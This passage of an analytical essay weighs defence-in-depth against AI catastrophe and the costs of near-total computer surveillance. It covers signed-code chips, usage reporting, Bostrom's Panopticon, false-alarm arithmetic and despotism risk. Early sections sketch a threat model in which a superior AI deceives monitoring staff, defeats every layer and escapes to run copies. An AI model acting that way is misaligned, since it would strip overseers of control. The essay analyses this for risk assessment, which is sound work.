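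The table also assumes that the danger stays constant, but more people will gain access to the capability as computation gets cheaper, so the yearly risk would rise unless the layers improved. If λ began at 0.016 and grew by 20 percent a year, the ten-year risk would be 34 percent rather than 15.

### A system more capable than its defenders

All these calculations assume that each layer has some chance of stopping an attacker. A system far more capable than the people defending against it might get past all of them. It could find flaws faster than anyone could fix them, deceive the staff who watch for trouble, and choose a form of attack for which nobody had prepared. The same gap in capability would then defeat monitoring, network security and outbreak response, so they would not work as separate layers.

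Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques with seven conditions under which such techniques may fail, including an extreme or sudden jump in capability. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a very fast catastrophe leaves no time for a response, and that an adversary trying to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans for survival.

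Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system can defeat both added layers every time. In the running example, the average yearly risk would then be about 12 percent, with 11 percentage points coming from that possibility. Adding more layers of the same kind would hardly help. The only useful additions would be layers that act before anybody creates or starts the system: limits on training and on the release of weights, tests of what a model can do, and oversight of the machines that could train or run it. The original argument for covering nearly every capable machine therefore still applies to this danger, even with defence in depth.

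One reply is that each layer's failure needs its own explanation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the rest, and that exceptional performance on a cognitive task does not establish a complete path to extinction. A system that can break into any network may still need laboratories, factories or human helpers, and physical work takes time. Dung and Mai also found notable differences between techniques. Their comparison left out monitoring and governance, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from the techniques they compared.

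But demanding better explanations does not make the layers independent. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure. If nobody can say how a superior system would defeat a layer, that may only be because nobody has thought of the method it would use.

The reply is strongest for misuse. A person who runs a downloaded model at home still has limited money, time and skill, and the defenders may have better AI. DNA screening and outbreak response act on materials and infections, so they don't depend on defenders being smarter than the model. The reply is also plausible for an escaped system that is no more capable than the systems defending against it, since people may be able to find its copies and shut them down before it does great harm.

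The objection is strongest for loss of control over a system more capable than any its defenders have. Such a system would probably appear first in a large data centre, because home computers can run only models that are a year or two behind the leading ones. An escaped model running on an ordinary machine would therefore usually face defenders with stronger AI. Defenders could lose that advantage if development of the leading models were halted for a long time, or if they could not trust their own best systems.

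## What near-total coverage would involve and cost

Overseeing home and office computers would be a far larger task than inspecting data centres, and even people who plan for a halt in AI development have said little about how to do it. Peter Barnett and colleagues at MIRI list it among many possible measures. Governments could limit sales of personal computers and gaming cards, and might require monitoring of certain hardware. The researchers hope to exempt consumer machines unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computation. A related MIRI agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leaves the question of which computers to monitor during a halt to future research.

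### From sales records to cameras

The possible methods range from keeping sales records to filming people all day. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What overseers learn | Who has to cooperate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales limits and registration | Who bought which machine | Manufacturers and dealers | Machines already sold, and how owners use any machine |
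| Chips that run only signed code | Little or nothing, because the chip itself refuses unapproved programs | Chipmakers and an authority that approves software | Older or exempt chips, and misuse of approved programs |
| Built-in usage reporting | What kind of work a machine does | Chipmakers, software companies and owners | Older machines, and machines that stay offline |
| Network monitoring | What passes between machines | Internet and hosting companies | Work that stays on one machine |
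| Watching people | What people do, say and type | Every government and almost everyone else | Machines that work with nobody present |

Gun sales are a precedent for registering computers. In a discussion started by Leong (2020), *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, the commenter evelynciara pointed out that American gun dealers must keep sales records for at least 20 years. Some states also require owners to report lost or stolen guns. Similar records for computers would help investigators find a machine but would not stop anyone from using it, so registration alone provides no coverage in the strict sense.

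Sales limits would reduce the number of capable machines to oversee. One published plan would restrict consumer hardware only if production seemed on track to roughly double. Governments would then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, and they could exempt chips redesigned to be unsuitable for training AI. Such a redesign is hard because AI and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplying and adding big grids of numbers. Today's data-centre chips are specialised enough for a law to separate them from gaming cards, even if the exact boundary is arbitrary. But that boundary is useful only while ordinary chips are too weak to be dangerous.

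A rule that applied only to new devices would also take a long time to cover nearly all devices in use. If owners replaced a random sixth of all devices each year, 40 percent of the original machines would still be in use after five years and 16 percent after ten. Coverage would take about 25 years to reach 99 percent. Meanwhile, many of the old machines could become powerful enough for the dangerous capability as the computation it required fell.

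### Signed code on chips above $1,000

A chip that accepts only signed code checks each program for an approved authority's digital signature before running it. The check happens inside the device, so nobody needs to watch the owner. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a 2026 dispute on the site that governments could require this of AI chips costing more than $1,000 without meaningfully invading anyone's life. He pointed out that iPhones and Android phones already run only signed code, as do the consoles on which most people play video games.

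Tarleton objected that controlling widely used hardware is drastically more invasive than inspecting nuclear sites, because it limits what far more people can do. He conceded that little would change in practice, and the important freedoms would survive, if people could still easily buy unrestricted general-purpose processors. He could also see why someone might call the rule no more invasive than nuclear inspection if only a few chipmakers had to comply. But he thought phones and consoles were weaker precedents than they seemed, since no law requires their restrictions and anyone who dislikes them can buy an ordinary computer.

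Habryka and Tarleton disagreed less than it first seemed, because Habryka was defending a rule for a world in which laptops are still harmless. He accepted that drastic and invasive measures would be unavoidable if laptops became dangerous. The rule would then have to cover ordinary processors, which would eliminate the unrestricted computers that Tarleton's concession depended on.

The $1,000 threshold would already cover top gaming cards. Their owners could presumably still play signed games, but somebody who writes their own software would need permission to run it on the card.

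The authority would also have to decide what to do about general-purpose tools such as programming languages, which students and scientists use for work that no official can foresee. If it approves such a tool without restrictions, it has approved many things that people might later build with it. If it refuses, owners cannot program their own machines. This is much less of a problem on phones because people who want to write software can use another computer.

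### Reporting what computers do

Under usage reporting, people would remain free to write programs, but overseers would learn what kind of work each machine was doing. This would count as coverage only if reports arrived soon enough for somebody to intervene. That may be feasible for a months-long training run, but much harder for a model that answers a few dangerous questions in an afternoon.

Peter Barnett and colleagues think monitoring through software may be easier to subvert than other methods. In the discussion Leong started, evelynciara similarly says that more skilled owners of home computers could remove a monitoring program. Governments would therefore probably want to build the reporting into the hardware, which would again mean a long wait for people to replace old machines. Personal computers also hold letters, medical records and business secrets, so owners would have to trust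 that the reports left these out.

Network monitoring would need no new chips. Internet companies could look for someone downloading a dangerous model or linking many machines together, although encryption would hide most of the content. Download size would do little to identify models small enough to run on a home graphics card, because they take up at most about 23 GB, less than many video games. Once a model is on a machine, the machine's owner can use it without sending anything over the network.

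Investigators could combine these methods, using registration records to locate a machine and usage reports to decide when to visit. But both methods would miss some machines, such as an old computer that stays offline.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system that would remove the need to monitor computers by watching the people who use them. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station for a "freedom officer" to review. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore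 repeated warnings may be arrested.

People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, such as in most indoor spaces and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts automatically, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. Because the cameras can see screens and keyboards, the authorities do not have to break encryption.

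Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of world output. He assumes this price rather than estimating it from a design. At that price, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, saving money on police, courts and prisons.

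The cost would depend heavily on how often officers had to review what the software flagged. Suppose governments employed one officer for every 1,000 people at $40,000 a year. Their pay would take up $40 of the $140 per person. If the officers worked 40 hours a week, about 1.9 million of them would be on duty at any time, and if each review took ten minutes, they could check each person about once a month. If the software flagged everyone once a day, governments would need about 30 times as many officers, whose pay alone would come to $1,200 a year for each person monitored.

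Cost is probably not the decisive objection. If the system reduced the yearly chance of what Bostrom calls devastation by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 1.2 million lives a year. Each would cost about $930,000, well below the $10 million or more at which American regulators commonly value preventing a death.

The Panopticon would be better at catching a person who assembles a weapon than one who misuses a computer, because an officer watching someone type might not know whether the work was dangerous. The system would also miss an escaped AI model running on an unattended machine, so governments would still need to monitor computers to protect against loss of control.

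Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, partly because people already know them well, though he lists several later. He uses the Panopticon to show what very intensive surveillance might look like, and does not recommend building it now.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose governments monitored 5 billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each day. A typical computer would cause a false alarm only once in about 2,700 years, but the system would still produce 5,000 false alarms a day, or 1.8 million a year. With the 80 attempts a year assumed earlier, investigators would face about 23,000 false alarms for each real attempt, even if the system caught every one.

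The world could staff the investigations. If each took one investigator a full day, 5,000 people, plus enough others to cover weekends and holidays, could handle them all. The greater burden would fall on the device owners. A phone call about an unusual program would be a nuisance, but searching innocent people's homes 1.8 million times a year would be a serious abuse.

One false alarm per million may also be too optimistic, because people use the same kind of arithmetic to play games, edit video and run legal AI models. A rate of one per 10,000 would produce half a million false alarms a day.

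Governments could check each alarm a second time before sending anyone. If this check dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms, 50 a day would remain, or about 230 for each real attempt. But if it also dismissed one real attempt in ten, effective leakage would be at least 10 percent, far above the one in 8,000 that might be required. So governments could not dismiss an alarm merely because it was probably false.

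Bostrom expects that after easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed several cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, a system for monitoring computers could raise only one false alarm per 230 million device-days. Before any attack, people would presumably tolerate far fewer mistakes.

Alarms would be more informative if the main danger were carelessness. If the system caught all one million careless runs a year in the earlier example and still raised 1.8 million false alarms, more than one alarm in three would be genuine. Officials could respond to most of them with a warning, as they would to a breach of safety rules at work.

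### What surveillance could do to a free society

Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* considers a best case for worldwide surveillance, in which good people run the system, it works extremely well, the public has agreed to it democratically, and it covers every country. Brewer still expects it to discourage unusual ideas, because people often need privacy while forming opinions that others may dislike. She also worries that trust might lose some of its value when everyone is watched, and that governments might neglect other defences.

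She then drops the assumptions one at a time. Bad rulers could use the system to suppress their opponents and keep power indefinitely, and people who want to do harm would have a reason to seek jobs in the surveillance service. An unreliable system would miss attacks and punish innocent people, while giving everyone a false sense of security. People would be less likely to comply if the public had not agreed to the system. If some countries stayed out, an attacker could work in one of them. Brewer tentatively concludes that the costs probably outweigh the benefits.

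In the discussion below the post, Brewer accepted that people who had always lived under trusted surveillance might remain free-thinking and eccentric. She named totalitarianism as the main problem. That seems the right emphasis, because a permanent despotism might outweigh a serious chance of more than a billion deaths, while conformity, though a real loss, would hardly do so.

Bostrom himself says that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, since the rulers could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better way to live. Matthew Barnett objects to a long pause because of this danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours a halt, but rates its risk of authoritarian lock-in as medium and its other main risks as low.

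In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe. Discussing the essay, he pointed out that a government does not need to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might even create them to keep its position. He thinks building such a state would probably do more harm than good, even if people knew a devastating technology was coming.

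Controls on computers could be especially useful to a despot because people use computers for so much of what they say and read. An authority that can refuse to sign a program for training dangerous AI could also refuse to sign a private messaging program. The system might also gain purposes that nobody intended at the start. In Leong's discussion, evelynciara expects governments to take a system built to stop weapons of mass destruction and use it first against ordinary terrorism and eventually for general surveillance.

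Bostrom limits his argument to preventing acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Running an AI model at home is different, because millions of people do it for ordinary reasons. To stop the few dangerous uses, overseers would have to scrutinise mostly harmless behaviour. That would make it easier for a government to expand the list of forbidden uses without anyone noticing.

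### Whether surveillance would create more attackers

Surveillance could also add to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of this group. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

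Ćirković warns that expanding surveillance and policing, even when well intended, may radicalize more people. He presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals, and wants governments to work against totalitarian movements. He also suggests mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, which might let governments watch a few fields closely instead of everyone.

*The Three-Body Problem* is a novel, so it is weak evidence about how often repression produces mass murderers, and it also has a villain motivated by radical environmentalism. But we can calculate how much repression would have to increase attempts before the expected number of successes returned to its old level. If surveillance reduced the share of attempts that get through from 100 percent to 1 percent, attempts would have to increase a hundredfold. If it reduced that share only to 50 percent, attempts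 would have to double. Radicalization is therefore a much stronger argument against oppressive but leaky surveillance than against a system that catches nearly everyone.

### Limiting the power of the overseers

Supporters can reply that good design would prevent much of the harm. Bostrom discusses "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a given decision. Brewer gives an example from police work. To find a phone that was near several crime scenes, investigators used to collect a list, for each scene, of every number that had connected to the nearby masts. Cryptographers have developed a way to reveal only the numbers that appear on all the lists.

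A computer could check its own work and report only an apparent violation, without anyone seeing the owner's files. This would protect people from curious officials, and it might make false alarms less damaging if investigators could resolve them without opening private data. It would offer less protection against a government that took control of the whole system. If the government could change the definition of a violation, even a very private design might enforce an oppressive rule. Independent control over rule updates would therefore matter as much as encryption.

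Governments could also build the system in advance but leave most of it switched off. Bostrom thinks this could give them the capacity they need when the warning is short. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that an established surveillance system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands. Bostrom agrees that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

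He suggests that a careful project might still make tyranny less likely, because frightened governments might otherwise build a much worse system in a hurry after a disaster. A project that begins in calmer times could include safeguards and make the emergency system unnecessary. This is plausible, but only if the safeguards survive the emergency, when governments would have the strongest reason to remove them.

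The more basic reply is that catastrophe would be worse. Leong agreed with evelynciara that mass surveillance would be terrifying, but feared that living without it could be more terrifying once one person could kill thousands or millions. Gun registration works tolerably well when an attacker might kill a hundred people, but Leong suspected that a similarly limited system would fail when an attacker could kill far more. When a commenter made a similar point to Brewer, she agreed that surveillance might sometimes be worth it, depending on whether it reduced the danger from attackers more than it increased the danger of totalitarianism and misuse.

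### How likely the catastrophe has to be

We can turn this crux into a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe over the next century if governments use every cheaper measure but do not adopt near-total coverage. Let *r* be the share of that risk that coverage would remove, and *q* the extra chance of lasting despotism that it would create. Finally, let *d* be how bad the despotism would be compared with the catastrophe, so that *d* is 1 if they are equally bad. Leaving aside the other costs, coverage is worthwhile if

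*p* > *q* × *d* / *r*

The table shows the smallest chance of catastrophe that would justify coverage if *q* is 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| How bad the despotism would be | If coverage removes 90% of the risk | If it removes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth as bad as the catastrophe | 1.1% | 2% |
| Equally bad | 5.6% | 10% |
| Five times as bad | 28% | 50% |

The choice of row depends partly on which kind of catastrophe people fear. Many people would consider extinction worse than even a very long tyranny, because people might eventually overthrow a despot, whereas extinction would leave nobody to recover. But civilization might recover within a few generations from a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, while a despotism with perfect surveillance might never end.

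Supporters who think despotism is unlikely, or much less bad than the catastrophe, need only a fairly small probability of catastrophe to justify coverage. At 80 attempts a year, the risk over a century reaches 5.6 percent if each attempt has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of succeeding, and 50 percent, the highest figure in the table, if the chance is about 1 in 11,500. Someone who believes that one attempt in a thousand would succeed despite all the cheaper measures should expect a catastrophe within the century, and on these assumptions has a strong case for coverage.

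The critics' case depends on the chance of catastrophe being below the relevant threshold. They can argue, as Montague does, that individuals almost never have the means to cause such a disaster, or that screening, vaccines and other defences would stop most attempts. They can also argue that the chance of despotism is much higher than 5 percent. Doubling *q* doubles every figure in the table. If coverage carried a 20 percent chance of a despotism five times as bad as the catastrophe, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Including the money spent, the loss of privacy and the increased conformity would raise the thresholds further.

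Bostrom says the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A small probability can still matter when the harm is enormous, but that also applies to the probability, *q*, that global surveillance leads to permanent despotism. Neither side has a reliable estimate of *q*, since no government has ever watched everyone on Earth.

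The case for the system also depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose that, because of gaps in coverage, it removed only 10 percent of the risk but still carried a 5 percent chance of despotism as bad as the catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe would then have to exceed 50 percent for the system to be worth adopting, compared with 5.6 percent if it removed 90 percent of the risk.
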